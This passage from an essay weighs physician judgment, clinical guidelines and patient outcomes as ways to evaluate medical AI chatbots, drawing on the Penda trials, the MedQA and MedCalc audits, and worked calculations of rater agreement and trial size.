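Expert feedback is also slow and expensive, while models change within months. Checking the MedQA question set alone took Saab and colleagues roughly 255 hours of physicians' time. Companies often choose or pay the physicians who evaluate their tools, as OpenAI did at Penda and Nolla does in Utah. Official approval is no substitute for better evidence, since Prof. Valmed, the first certified chatbot, did no better than uncertified ones.

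One view is that patients' outcomes should decide whether a tool is good, because better health is the purpose of medicine. Where outcomes are unavailable, this view holds that testers should use guidelines, which are public and rest on evidence that anyone can examine. The Penda trials seem to support this view, since experts saw a clear improvement but patients' health did not measurably change.

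### Replies to the critics

Disagreement between raters usually hides a real difference instead of creating a false one. Suppose that a tool cuts true errors from 40% of visits to 30%, and that physicians notice 75% of true errors but also see errors in 30% of good visits. The difference they report will be:

reported difference = true difference × (0.75 + 0.70 − 1) = 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 points

Two such physicians would have a kappa of only about 0.2, close to the figures at Penda, but their ratings would understate the tool's benefit by more than half. The calculation assumes that physicians make the same kinds of mistakes with and without the tool. That assumption fails if the tool makes notes longer and physicians reward length, so the calculation addresses the objection about disagreement but not the one about shared preferences.

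Researchers can reduce the effect of shared preferences by asking narrower questions. A physician who has to calculate a score or mark a specific wrong statement has less room to reward style than one who chooses the better of two answers. Limiting answers to the same length would also help. Rewording the questions cannot correct a mistaken belief held by the whole profession, and the critics are right that only outcomes can do that.

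The cost is manageable if physicians check the cases where their judgment matters most. In the MedCalc audit, 50 questions were enough to show that the new answers were better than the old ones. Even the 255 hours for MedQA would cost under $40,000 at $150 an hour, a small sum for tools with hundreds of thousands of users. Independent review is harder to arrange because a regulator or a group of hospitals would have to choose and pay the physicians. None of the studies at Penda or the pilots in Utah worked entirely that way.

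Guidelines still depend on experts, who write them and have to decide whether they fit a patient. Yan and colleagues found that chatbots often apply guidelines too broadly. It takes a physician to notice this. Guidelines are a good standard for checking a first-line drug or a maximum dose, but much less useful for checking advice about a patient with three diseases.

Measuring outcomes also depends on expert judgment more than the critics allow. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures. Outcomes measured without expert judgment can mislead. In the earlier Penda study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients felt better served when they received medicine, whether or not they needed it.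 If so, a clinic that judged its tools by how few patients sought care elsewhere would reward unnecessary prescriptions.

Deaths and hospital stays are the hardest outcomes to dispute, but they are too rare in primary care for most trials to detect a change. By the formula above, detecting a fall in their rate from 0.4% to 0.3% would take about 110,000 patients, or about 165,000 after allowing for patients who share a clinician. Few developers will run such a trial for every new model. Physicians can check answers quickly enough to catch many errors before a tool reaches patients, and a large trial every few years could test whether the answers physicians prefer are also better for patients.
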